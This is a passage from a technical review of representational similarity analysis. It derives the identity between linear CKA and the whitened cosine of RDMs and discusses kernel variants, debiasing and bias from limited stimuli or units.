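|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the top row by the entries of $G_A$ gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the distance between stimuli 1 and 2 in system A.

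### Why TT′ is V

The entries of $TT^\top$ are the inner products of the rows of T. A row multiplied by itself gives 4, because it contains four entries of 1 or −1. Rows for two pairs that share one stimulus overlap only in that stimulus's diagonal entry, where both have a 1, so their product is 1. Rows for pairs with no stimulus in common don't overlap, and their product is 0. Thus

$$TT^\top = V .$$

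The match follows from how noise enters the distances. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two independent repetitions that contain only noise, which has the same variance for every stimulus and is uncorrelated between stimuli. Each entry of $E_1E_2^\top$ is a sum over channels of a noise value from one repetition times a noise value from the other. The K² entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. T turns them into crossvalidated distances, so the covariance of those distances is proportional to $TT^\top$. Two distances that share a stimulus have correlated errors because both use that stimulus's diagonal entry.

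Diedrichsen and colleagues explain the match in much the same way but refer to the entries of G, which they define as centered. The explanation works only before centering, because each row of a centered matrix sums to zero and so its entries can't all be uncorrelated. The result still holds because centering doesn't change the distances.

### Recovering G from the distances

The published proof skips a step when it goes directly from $d = T\,\mathrm{vec}(G)$ and the pattern of $TT^\top$ to the final formula. T has K² columns but only K(K−1)/2 rows, so many different K by K matrices produce the same distances. The missing step is to show that, of these matrices, the formula recovers G.

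To see this, reshape each row of T into a K by K matrix and call it $C_{ij}$. It has 1 at positions (i, i) and (j, j), −1 at (i, j) and (j, i), and 0 elsewhere. Every $C_{ij}$ is symmetric with rows that sum to zero, like G. Moreover, G is a weighted sum of these matrices:

$$G = -\sum_{i<j} G_{ij}\,C_{ij} .$$

When i ≠ j, the only matrix in the sum with a nonzero entry at position (i, j) is $C_{ij}$, and that entry is −1, so the sum equals $G_{ij}$ there. At position (i, i), the sum equals minus the total of the other entries in row i of G, which is $G_{ii}$ because the row sums to zero. The rows of T therefore span all symmetric doubly centered matrices.

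Now let g be the vector of the entries $-G_{ij}$ for all pairs i < j. The weighted sum says that $\mathrm{vec}(G) = T^\top g$, so

$$d = T\,\mathrm{vec}(G) = TT^\top g = Vg .$$

V is invertible because all its eigenvalues are positive. This gives $g = V^{-1}d$ and

$$\mathrm{vec}(G) = T^\top V^{-1} d .$$

Multiplying a list of distances by $V^{-1}$ thus gives the off-diagonal entries of G with their signs reversed. For system B, $V^{-1}(0, 9, 9)^\top$ is $(-1, 2, 2)^\top$, and the corresponding entries of $G_B$ are 1, −2 and −2.

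It matters that G has its origin at the mean response, because the cosine between two inner-product matrices depends on the origin. With stimulus 1 as the origin, the cosine for A and B is 0.2, whereas linear CKA is 0. rsatoolbox's *Riemannian Distances* describes another linear, reversible conversion that does place the origin at one of the stimuli, but it is used with a different comparator, whose value doesn't depend on which stimulus is chosen.

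### The identity

With G recovered from d, the numerator of linear CKA takes one line:

$$\mathrm{tr}(G_A G_B) = \mathrm{vec}(G_A)^\top \mathrm{vec}(G_B) = d_A^\top V^{-1}\,TT^\top\,V^{-1} d_B = d_A^\top V^{-1} d_B .$$

The final step uses $TT^\top = V$ to cancel one of the two inverses. Setting B equal to A gives $\mathrm{tr}(G_A^2) = d_A^\top V^{-1}d_A$, the equation behind the score of the equal-distance model. Putting these products into the definition of CKA gives

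$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{d_A^\top V^{-1} d_B}{\sqrt{d_A^\top V^{-1} d_A}\,\sqrt{d_B^\top V^{-1} d_B}} = \cos_V(d_A, d_B) .$$

Williams (2024) later reached a closely related result by centering the distance matrices themselves (*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*).

### Checking the identity on three stimuli

Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the sums of the distances in the two systems. With three stimuli, the whitened product is

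$$d_A^\top V^{-1} d_B = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_A^\top d_B - \tfrac{s_A s_B}{6}\right).$$

For A and B, this formula gives 0, as before. It gives 4 for A with itself and 36 for B with itself, the sums of the squared entries of $G_A$ and $G_B$. The covariance formula also gives 0 for A and B, because their response vectors, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), are orthogonal.

A result of zero could hide a scaling error, so a further check compares A with a system C, which has responses (1, 0, −1) and distances (1, 4, 1). The products of A's and C's distances sum to 9, and each system's distances sum to 6, so the whitened product is (9 − 6)/3 = 1. Each system's whitened product with itself is 4, so the whitened cosine is 1/4. This equals the square of the correlation between the responses of A and C, which is 0.5.

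| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine of the distances | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation of the distances | −1 | −0.50 |
| Whitened cosine of the distances | 0 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0 | 0.25 |

### What the zero means

A linear CKA of 0 means that every entry of $X^\top Y$ is zero, so no unit in A covaries with any unit in B across these stimuli. A linear regression that predicts B's responses from A's would have a slope of zero and do no better than predicting B's mean response.

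The plain cosine and the Pearson correlation disagree about A and B because both include the −18 from the deviations, but only the cosine includes the 36 from the average distances. Whitening divides the 36 by 2K = 6 and the −18 by K = 3, leaving 6 and −6, which cancel.

Neither the plain cosine nor the Pearson correlation shows whether one system's responses linearly predict the other's. In this example the responses don't, so a measure of linear prediction should equal zero.

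Two systems can be related even when their linear CKA is zero. Here, B's response is three times the square of A's response, minus 2, so A's response determines B's. This is unremarkable with only three stimuli, because a parabola can pass through any three points with different horizontal positions, but it can also happen with many stimuli. If one unit responds to an object's position relative to the center of a screen and another to its distance from the center, their linear CKA is zero when the positions are symmetric about the center. HSIC with a suitable nonlinear kernel can detect such relationships.

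### Computing the score without V

The identity makes the whitened cosine practical for large experiments. With 1,000 stimuli there are 499,500 distances, so V has about 250 billion entries and would take up roughly two terabytes at eight bytes per entry. G has one million entries. A program can double-center both RDMs and take the cosine of the results.

This is the faster calculation in rsatoolbox. For the whitened Pearson correlation, the program first removes the mean distance from each RDM. Users select the whitened cosine with the option "cosine_cov" and can supply a noise covariance between stimuli if the errors don't have the 4, 1, 0 pattern.

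The shortcut works for crossvalidated distances too. Let $X_m$ be the response table from repetition m. Averaging the products of different repetitions gives

$$\tilde G = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_m\sum_{n\neq m} H X_m X_n^\top H .$$

Replacing G with $\tilde G$ in the cosine gives the WUC if V has the 4, 1, 0 pattern. Unlike ordinary linear CKA, the WUC can be negative, because $\tilde G$ contains no products of a repetition with itself.

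When there are far more stimuli than units, even G becomes too large, and the covariance formula takes less memory. Kornblith and colleagues compared their Transformers on 75,804 tokens (words and word fragments). A Gram matrix for that many tokens has about 5.7 billion entries. For two layers with 512 units each, the covariance formula needs only the responses and three matrices of 262,144 entries each. *SOTAlign* (2026), a method for aligning vision and language models, uses the same formula to save memory.

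## 2024 to 2025: A second derivation and the scope of the identity

Double-centering two RDMs and taking the cosine of the results is a quick way to compute the whitened cosine. It also leads to a proof of the identity that needs neither V nor any assumption about noise. Williams presented this approach at a workshop in 2024 and, in a short 2025 paper, stated the result for any positive definite kernel, which includes the nonlinear versions of CKA that the 2021 proof did not cover.

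### The proof by double centering

A positive definite kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product after some transformation of the responses, possibly into a space with infinitely many dimensions. Let L be the K by K table of a kernel's values for one system. The kernel's own squared distance follows from the same formula as before:

$$d_{ij} = L_{ii} + L_{jj} - 2L_{ij} .$$

If the column a holds the diagonal entries of L, the whole distance matrix is

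$$D = a\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}a^\top - 2L .$$

Multiplying by H on both sides removes the first two terms, because $H\mathbf{1} = 0$. This leaves

$$HDH = -2\,HLH .$$

In the cosine between two systems, the numerator gains a factor of (−2)(−2) = 4. The two lengths in the denominator each gain a factor of 2, so everything cancels:

$$\cos(HD_AH,\; HD_BH) = \cos(HL_AH,\; HL_BH) .$$

The right-hand side is CKA. If the kernel is the inner product, D contains squared Euclidean distances and the score is linear CKA.

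Whitening and double centering produce lists of different lengths, K(K−1)/2 numbers in one case and K² in the other. The angles between the lists are the same because, for squared Euclidean distances,

$$d_A^\top V^{-1} d_B = \mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B) = \tfrac14\,\mathrm{tr}(HD_AH\,HD_BH) .$$

### Who had proved what

Williams writes that researchers in neuroscience and deep learning seem to have overlooked the connection, or at least underappreciated it. The second description is more accurate, since Diedrichsen and colleagues had already published the linear case. Williams cites their paper, but for statistical methods that CKA users could borrow. Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, had also proved, as a step toward a result about Gaussian kernels, that CKA gives the same score for −½ times the squared distances as for inner products.

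The algebra is older still. In 2007 Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced the distance covariance, a measure of dependence between two variables that uses only distances between observations. It looked much like HSIC, but a 2009 attempt to connect the two failed because no kernel that depends only on the difference between two points reproduces the distance covariance. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, solved the problem with kernels that also depend on where the points lie:

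$$k(z,z') = \tfrac12\big[\rho(z,z_0) + \rho(z',z_0) - \rho(z,z')\big] .$$

Here ρ is the distance and $z_0$ is any fixed point. They proved that the distance covariance is four times HSIC, where the 4 is again the product of two factors of −2. The choice of $z_0$ makes no difference because two kernels produce the same distances exactly when they differ by a term of the form f(z) + f(z'), and centering removes such terms.

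They also explained which distances have a kernel. For every set of stimuli and all weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to zero, the distances must satisfy

$$\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\rho(z_i,z_j) \le 0 .$$

For an RDM, this means that −½HDH has no negative eigenvalues. Sejdinovic and colleagues wanted to test whether two random variables are independent and did not discuss neural representations. Williams credits them with essentially the same result and applies it to RSA.

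Only the 2021 proof gives a statistical reason to double-center an RDM. When the noise is equal and independent across stimuli, double centering gives the errors of the distances their proper weights. The proof also shows how to change those weights when the noise is unequal. Williams's version is much shorter and works for more kernels, but it takes centering as given.

### Three points that cannot score below 1/3

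Williams illustrates the effect of centering with two systems, each representing three stimuli as points in a plane. Their linear CKA is 0, but the plain cosine of their squared distances is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points. Systems A and B of the running example also have a linear CKA of 0, and their plain cosine is exactly 1/3.

The limit follows from how close every three-point RDM is to the list of equal distances, e = (1, 1, 1). With three stimuli, the entries of d sum to 3 tr(G) and their squares sum to

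$$\lVert d\rVert^2 = 3\,\mathrm{tr}(G^2) + \tfrac32(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac92(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2 ,$$

because $\mathrm{tr}(G^2)$ can't exceed $(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2$ when no eigenvalue is negative. Therefore

$$\cos(d,e) = \frac{3\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{\sqrt3\,\lVert d\rVert} \ge \sqrt{\tfrac23} ,$$

so the angle between d and e is at most 35.3°. Two such RDMs are then at most 70.5° apart, and the cosine of that angle is 1/3.

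With more stimuli the plain cosine can go lower. If one system separates only stimulus 1 from the rest and another separates only stimulus 2, their RDMs share a single nonzero pair and the plain cosine is 1/(K−1). But unrelated systems don't usually look like this. Suppose each of two unrelated systems has p independent units with normally distributed responses of equal variance. Each squared distance then has a mean proportional to 2p and a variance proportional to 8p, so with many stimuli the plain cosine approaches

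$$\frac{(2p)^2}{(2p)^2 + 8p} = \frac{p}{p+2} .$$

For ten units this is 0.83, while linear CKA approaches 0. Adding stimuli therefore doesn't cure the inflation that Williams describes.

Williams suggests that such inflation is undesirable but says that whether to center RDMs needs more research. Earlier work had partly answered this question for noisy data. Whitening usually improved model comparison in tests by Diedrichsen and colleagues and by Schütt and colleagues, and double centering is the same as whitening when the noise is equal and independent.

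Those tests don't determine which measure to use for two networks without noise. That choice depends on what a score of 0 should mean. Linear CKA is 0 when neither network's responses linearly predict the other's. For most comparisons, this seems a more useful reference point than the zero of the plain cosine, though the equal-distance model still scores above 0 on linear CKA.

### Gaussian kernels compare saturating distances

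The Gaussian kernel is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\ell)$, where ℓ controls its width. Its value for a stimulus with itself is 1, so the corresponding distance is

$$\tilde d_{ij} = 2 - 2\exp(-d_{ij}/\ell) .$$

This rises with the squared distance $d_{ij}$ but levels off at 2. CKA with a Gaussian kernel is therefore the whitened cosine of transformed distances, where all large values of $d_{ij}$ map to nearly the same value.

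Williams links this to topological RSA, which Lin (2023) developed for brain data in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*. Lin argues that differences among very small distances mean little because noise hides them, and that extra distance between two stimuli means little once they are almost perfectly distinguishable. The method therefore sets distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and scales the distances in between linearly. Lin trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different random seeds and tried to identify layers in a copy held out from the analysis. Settings that emphasized which stimuli are neighbors identified layers about as well as settings that kept more of the geometry.

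The correspondence with Gaussian CKA is looser than the identity for linear CKA. The Gaussian formula has no lower threshold, and for small distances it is roughly proportional to $d_{ij}$. No positive definite kernel can produce Lin's lower threshold in general. If three stimuli are evenly spaced on a line, with the distances between neighbors just under the threshold, the method sets both of those distances to 0 but leaves the outer pair apart, which is impossible for points in any space. Double-centering such a matrix still gives a score, but that score is not CKA with a positive definite kernel.

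The width ℓ determines how much Gaussian CKA differs from linear CKA. For systems A and B, only A's width matters, because B has just two distinct responses:

| Kernel for system A | CKA with system B |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 4 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 100 | 0.005 |
| Linear | 0 |

Alvarez proved that this convergence is general. When ℓ is large, $\exp(-d/\ell)$ is close to 1 − d/ℓ. Centering removes the 1, and normalization removes the factor 1/ℓ, which leaves the squared distances. Let σ be the kernel width as a multiple of the median distance, and let ρ now be the largest distance divided by the median distance, using the larger value of the two systems. For wide kernels, the difference from linear CKA is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)². Alvarez recommends choosing σ below ρ to capture nonlinear structure. In high-dimensional spaces, distances tend to be nearly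 equal and ρ is close to 1, so even a moderately wide Gaussian kernel may add little.

The convergence depends on centering. In a counterexample with two stimuli, Alvarez finds that the uncentered linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80, while the uncentered Gaussian score is 1 at every width.

### Distance correlation uses plain distances

Sejdinovic and colleagues showed that Euclidean distance raised to any power 0 < q ≤ 2 has a kernel. With q = 2, the score is linear CKA. With q = 1, it compares double-centered tables of unsquared distances and equals the square of the distance correlation. Khandaita and Gerken (2026) call the squared value "distance correlation" in *From Layers to Networks*, so published numbers may differ by a square root.

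In the running example, the plain distances are (2, 1, 1) in A and (0, 3, 3) in B. The three-stimulus formula for the whitened product gives 2/3 between the systems, 10/9 for A with itself and 4 for B with itself. The squared distance correlation is therefore

$$\frac{2/3}{\sqrt{(10/9)\times 4}} \approx 0.32 .$$

Unlike linear CKA, distance correlation can detect nonlinear relationships such as the quadratic one between A and B. But the value of 0.32 is weak evidence, because with q below 2 the score is positive for any two systems that give every stimulus a distinct response, even unrelated ones. An investigator therefore needs a significance test to interpret it.

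Smaller powers make the score more sensitive to fine structure, much as a narrower Gaussian kernel does. Sejdinovic and colleagues tested this on pairs of variables that were dependent but uncorrelated, and on pairs whose dependence followed a sine wave of increasing frequency. In both cases, q = 1/3 detected the dependence more often than q = 1. They call q = 1 a reasonable rule of thumb but not the most powerful choice for either dataset.

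Khandaita and Gerken proved that any score that, like these, depends only on double-centered matrices and ignores the scale of each can be rewritten as a comparison of two tables of transition probabilities. Each table describes a random walk between stimuli. By taking several steps of the walk instead of one, they obtained coarser-scale versions of both CKA and distance correlation.

### Which comparisons the identity covers

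| Comparison of two RDMs | Relation to CKA |
|---|---|
| Whitened cosine, squared Euclidean distances without crossvalidation, V for equal and independent noise | equals linear CKA |
| The same with correlation distances | equals linear CKA after standardizing each response pattern |
| The same with distances from another kernel | equals CKA with that kernel |
| WUC, V for equal and independent noise | linear CKA formula with a crossvalidated Gram matrix; can be negative |
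| Whitened cosine, V for unequal or correlated noise | a weighted relative of linear CKA |
| Whitened Pearson correlation | linear CKA formula after removing the equal-distance part of each G; can be negative |
| Plain cosine, plain Pearson correlation, Spearman, tau-a, rho-a | no identity |

The phrase "equal and independent noise" describes the choice of V and places no condition on the data. The identity holds for two networks without noise and for recordings with any kind of noise. However, V may not describe the errors in the recordings, in which case the score loses its statistical justification.

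A response pattern can be standardized by subtracting its mean across units and then dividing by the length of the result. The squared distance between two standardized patterns is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation, which is twice their correlation distance. A whitened cosine of correlation distances is therefore linear CKA on standardized patterns, and it can differ greatly from linear CKA on the original ones. For example, the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a squared distance of 14 but a correlation distance of 0. *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models*, a study of networks that process the sense of body position, computes linear CKA from the layers' responses and RDMs from correlation distance. Whitening those RDMs would not make the two analyses match unless the CKA analysis also standardized the patterns. Standardizing also makes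 the noise unequal across patterns, because weaker responses are divided by a smaller length. A response half as long as another ends up with about four times the noise variance.

**Crossvalidation.** Diedrichsen and colleagues describe the WUC as the unbiased version of linear CKA, although "unbiased" has several meanings in this literature. With two stimuli, linear CKA is always 1 if both systems separate them, since any positive distance is a multiple of any other. But the WUC is −1 if noise makes one system's crossvalidated distance negative.

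When the noise variance differs between stimuli, V no longer has the 4, 1, 0 pattern and ordinary double centering gives the wrong weights. If the noise is independent between stimuli, a similar shortcut works. It subtracts a weighted mean response, with weights inversely proportional to the noise variances, and divides each stimulus's deviation from that mean by the stimulus's noise standard deviation. The cosine between the resulting Gram matrices equals the whitened cosine with the correct V. If the noise variance of stimulus 1 is twice that of the others, the scaled deviations are (0.85, −0.80, 0.20) for A and (0.85, 1.20, −1.80) for B, and the score rises from 0 to about 0.05. If the noise is also correlated between stimuli, multiplying by the inverse square root of the noise covariance matrix replaces the division.

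**Whitened Pearson correlation.** Subtracting the mean distance from every entry of d changes the Gram matrix to

$$G - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G)}{K-1}\,H .$$

H is, up to scale, the Gram matrix of a system in which all stimuli are equally far apart. In the running example, $G_A$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 along two perpendicular patterns, and $G_B$ has 0 and 6 along the same patterns. The subtraction turns these into (1, −1) and (−3, 3), whose cosine is −1. The matrix subtracted from G is also the average of G over all shuffles of its stimulus labels. The whitened Pearson correlation therefore averages 0 over these shuffles, whereas linear CKA can't, because it is never negative.

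When no identity links two scores, how much they differ in practice depends on the data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people's brains respond to scenes, measured how well small areas of cortex aligned across people and with vision and language models. Replacing the Pearson correlation with Spearman's coefficient barely changed the results, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 across areas. With CKA the correlation was still high, at 0.91, but scores rose in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and fell in early visual areas. The study attributes this shift to CKA's sensitivity to the largest components of the responses. The choice of score could therefore change which area appears to align best, even when the overall maps look alike.

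*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) analyzes how recording few neurons affects CKA, then uses the equivalence to extend its results to centered RSA. The restriction to centered RSA is correct, because the results carry over only where the formulas match. It excludes most published RSA studies that use ranks or plain correlations.

### Three operations called whitening

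The word "whitening" causes some of the confusion about how these scores relate, because researchers use it for three different calculations:

| What the calculation evens out | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise across channels | the responses | Mahalanobis distance |
| The variance of a system's own features across stimuli | the responses | canonical correlation |
| Errors of the distances | the list d | whitened cosine |

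To even out measurement noise, an investigator estimates its covariance $\Sigma_P$ between channels and multiplies the responses by $\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$. This gives less weight to noisy voxels and to groups of voxels whose noise rises and falls together. With more voxels than measurements, the estimate of $\Sigma_P$ has no inverse, so Diedrichsen and colleagues mix it with a version that ignores correlations between voxels. They report that a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 on this simpler version works well for fMRI. Multiplying by $\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$ changes the geometry, and therefore linear CKA, but the identity still holds for the new responses. V also keeps the same pattern, so the WUC can use crossvalidated Mahalanobis distances without further adjustment.

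Whitening a system's features instead multiplies the centered responses X by $(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$. All units then have equal variance across the stimuli and no correlation with each other. If the two systems have p and q units, with fewer units than stimuli and no redundant ones, linear CKA becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sqrt{pq}} ,$$

where the $r_i$ are the canonical correlations. When p = q, this is the average squared canonical correlation. The step discards the eigenvalues that linear CKA uses as weights. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* notes that canonical correlation is sensitive to small perturbations when a system's variances differ greatly between directions. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* points out that linear CKA resembles a fully regularized form of canonical correlation, in which no feature whitening remains.

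Whitening the errors of an RDM does not change the responses, so the whitened cosine can equal linear CKA on the original responses. Neither of the other operations can replace this whitening, because distances that share a stimulus have correlated errors even if the noise is uniform across channels.

The two operations on responses are easy to confuse because both multiply X by an inverse square root. They differ in the data used to estimate the covariance. Variation between repetitions of the same stimulus is noise, but variation between stimuli is mostly the signal being compared. Estimating $\Sigma_P$ from responses to different stimuli, without first subtracting each stimulus's average response, therefore partly whitens the features. A network that always responds the same way to the same image has no variation between repetitions, so whitening its units by their covariance across images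 is always feature whitening.

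## 2024 to 2026: What the identity leaves unsettled

A network that always responds the same way to an image also lacks the measurement noise that motivated whitening. Diedrichsen and colleagues found that whitened scores are nearly optimal for one task, choosing the model that generated a set of noisy responses. The identity with linear CKA also holds for noiseless networks, but it doesn't make CKA optimal for comparing them.

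### Without noise, V is a choice of weights

Suppose one of several candidate models generated an RDM without noise. That model's distances are proportional to the data, so it scores exactly 1, and every model with a different geometry scores less. This is true of the plain cosine, the whitened cosine and a cosine weighted by any other positive definite matrix. All of them pick the correct model, so whitening cannot improve the choice.

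The weights matter when no candidate is exactly right, which is normal when comparing two networks. V's weights favor fine structure and determine which discrepancies lower the score most. In a brain recording, these weights reflect how easily noise produces each pattern, but between two noiseless networks they are a convention that needs another justification.

Networks do vary for other reasons, such as their random starting weights, but this variation need not follow V. No single weighting seems to be best in every case, since linear CKA was better than canonical correlation at matching the layers of image networks but mostly worse on Transformers.

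### Why unrelated networks can score 0.91

Having few stimuli can inflate the whitened cosine even without noise. Suppose two networks have P units each, and every unit responds to each of the K stimuli with an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The networks have nothing in common. Each squared distance averages 2P, and the calculation that gave V for measurement noise shows that the distances vary around this average with covariance 2PV. With e as the vector of equal distances and f as the random variation,

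$$d = 2P\,e + f .$$

The variation in one network is independent of the variation in the other, so only the averages contribute to the expected numerator. Since $e^\top V^{-1}e = (K-1)/4$,

$$E(d_A^\top V^{-1} d_B) = 4P^2\cdot\frac{K-1}{4} = P^2(K-1) .$$

For a network compared with itself, f also contributes 2P for each of the K(K−1)/2 distances:

$$E(d_A^\top V^{-1} d_A) = P^2(K-1) + PK(K-1) .$$

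The ratio of these expected values is

$$\frac{P}{P+K} .$$

For two RDMs computed from random responses, the score is about 0.91 with 1,000 units and 100 stimuli, and it falls to 0.09 with 10,000 stimuli. The score is high with 100 stimuli because random responses in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so both RDMs resemble the equal-distance model.

The same effect occurs with real responses. If an investigator shuffles the stimulus labels of one system, the average linear CKA over all shuffles is exactly

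$$\frac{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}{K-1},$$

where R is each system's effective number of dimensions. This is the product of the two systems' scores with the equal-distance model. A network with 1,000 units but only 10 effective dimensions therefore causes little inflation.

Crossvalidation doesn't remove this inflation, because it removes only noise that changes between repetitions, and these features are the same in every repetition. For a noiseless network, the crossvalidated distances equal the ordinary ones. The inflation therefore affects the whitened unbiased cosine (WUC) as well as linear CKA. The Pearson correlation, its whitened version and the rank correlations all average zero over shuffles, so they aren't inflated.

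### Random and shuffled brain data

Brain studies often have more measurement channels than stimuli. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how this affects the kinds of comparison made in published studies. They first compared a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary linear CKA rose with the number of columns, while a debiased version, which corrects for having few stimuli, correctly stayed near zero.

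For systems of different sizes, the formula for the inflation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_A}{P_A+K}}\;\sqrt{\frac{P_B}{P_B+K}} .$$

In this test it rises from 0.07 to 0.71. Murphy and colleagues write that random data can push CKA to its maximum, but this happens only when both tables have many more columns than rows.

They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. The data included fMRI responses from three people to 720 images and magnetic recordings (MEG) from another three people to 1,854 images. They ran each comparison on the real data, on the same data with the images shuffled, and on a table of random numbers of the same size.

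Ordinary CKA scores were high for random numbers, and those for real fMRI data were only slightly above those for shuffled data. For MEG, real and shuffled data scored the same. Debiased CKA was near zero for both random numbers and shuffled data. For real data, it had small positive values for fMRI and none for MEG. Only the debiased version reproduced the known correspondence between early visual areas and early network layers.

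Region size is a particular problem in such studies. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. By the formula, pure noise from the larger region would score about twice as high as pure noise from the smaller one, whichever layer they are compared with. Crossvalidation would help, because this noise differs between repetitions. It would not correct the scores for shuffled data, where real responses are paired with the wrong images.

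Ordinary CKA gives different scores to shuffled brain recordings and random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest this is because CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain data. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for shuffled labels, is that neighboring voxels respond similarly, so real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than independent random numbers and score lower when shuffled. Giving the random numbers each voxel's mean and standard deviation did not change the results, which fits this explanation because the numbers were still independent across voxels.

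### Debiased CKA as a comparison of RDMs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a debiased CKA near zero as no more agreement than expected by chance. The calculation starts by setting the diagonal of each system's table of inner products to zero. It then replaces every off-diagonal entry $a_{ij}$ by

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{a_{i\cdot}+a_{\cdot j}}{K-2} + \frac{a_{\cdot\cdot}}{(K-1)(K-2)},$$

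where a dot indicates a sum over that index. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two resulting tables.

The same calculation works on squared distances. An off-diagonal inner product equals $-\tfrac12 d_{ij}$ plus one term for stimulus i and one for stimulus j. If $a_{ij} = b_i + b_j$ for any numbers b, the formula gives zero, so these terms disappear. What remains of the RDM has rows that sum to zero. Debiased CKA is therefore the cosine between two RDMs after removing the mean distance and one additive term per stimulus:

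$$\text{debiased CKA} = \frac{d_{A,2}^\top d_{B,2}}{\lVert d_{A,2}\rVert\,\lVert d_{B,2}\rVert} .$$

Here $d_{A,2}$ and $d_{B,2}$ are the parts of the RDMs in the eigenspace of V with eigenvalue 2. Whitening scales both by the same constant, so it doesn't change the cosine between them.

Removing the additive terms also removes some measurement bias. If the noise is independent between stimuli, it adds $v_i + v_j$ to each distance, up to a constant factor, where $v_i$ is the noise variance of stimulus $i$. Debiasing removes exactly this pattern, even without repeated measurements. It doesn't remove the bias from noise shared between stimuli, such as the correlated errors that Cai and colleagues found in fMRI. Debiasing crossvalidated distances corrects for both shared noise and the small number of stimuli.

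But debiasing also discards any real information in the additive terms. In the earlier example with four stimuli, where noise made stimulus 1 look too far from the others, the true model scores exactly 1 on debiased CKA. The rival model that set stimulus 1 apart has no score because debiasing removes everything in its RDM, so debiased CKA could not have shown that model to be right even if it had been.

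With three stimuli, debiasing reduces every RDM to zeros, so systems A and B of the running example have no debiased score either. Debiasing is designed for stimuli, such as photographs, that are sampled from a larger population. If an experiment includes all five fingers and the question is only about those fingers, there is no larger population to make estimates about.

### Too high for few stimuli, too low for few units

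Recording only some of a system's units causes a different bias, which debiased CKA leaves in place. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived its approximate size. If R is now the effective number of dimensions with unlimited units and stimuli, the average debiased score is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{R_A-1}{P_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{R_B-1}{P_B}\right)}} .$$

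In one simulation, two populations of neurons had the same 300-dimensional geometry, so the true CKA was 1. Sampling 200 neurons from each reduced the expected CKA to 0.40. The error comes from the denominator, where the same neurons appear twice in each product.

All three corrections remove products in which something multiplies itself:

| Correction | Products it removes | Problem it addresses |
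|---|---|---|
| Crossvalidation | a repetition with itself | measurement noise |
| Debiased CKA | a stimulus with itself | inflation from few stimuli |
| Correction for sampled units | also a unit with itself | scores that are too low with few units |

Whether a score is too high or too low depends on whether the investigator wants to generalize to more units or to more stimuli. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, analyze two independent sets of random responses and find the same ratio, P/(P+K). But they treat it as an underestimate of a true CKA of 1, because they keep the stimuli fixed and imagine recording ever more units, until all stimuli are equally far apart in both systems and the geometries match. With fixed units and ever more stimuli, the true CKA is 0. A score of 0.91 is therefore slightly too low when generalizing to more units and much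 too high when generalizing to more stimuli.

No correction can make CKA exactly unbiased for every pair of systems. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a system A in which all units have the same response curve. In system B, each unit has that curve with probability p, and otherwise a second curve that is uncorrelated with it. The true CKA is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}} .$$

If an investigator records N units from B, the number with A's curve follows a binomial distribution. The average of any estimate is a polynomial in p, but the true value is not, so the two can't agree over a whole range of p. The proof also applies to the whitened cosine because it is the same quantity.

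Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring a distance instead of a cosine. They subtract one centered Gram matrix from the other, each divided by its number of units, and sum the squared entries. The identity applies here as well, because

$$\lVert G_A-G_B\rVert_F^2 = (d_A-d_B)^\top V^{-1}(d_A-d_B) .$$

Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend minimizing this quantity when fitting a model to an RDM. It can be estimated without bias up to a scaling factor, and the most efficient way to reduce the estimate's error is to keep the numbers of stimuli and units about equal. If noise is correlated across neurons, two presentations of each stimulus are enough to remove the estimate's bias. Xiong and colleagues also compared six recordings from monkeys and four image networks. With small samples, their distance ordered the pairs by similarity more accurately than CKA. However, their distance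 changes when one system's responses grow, while CKA was designed to be unaffected by such changes.

### One stimulus can dominate the score

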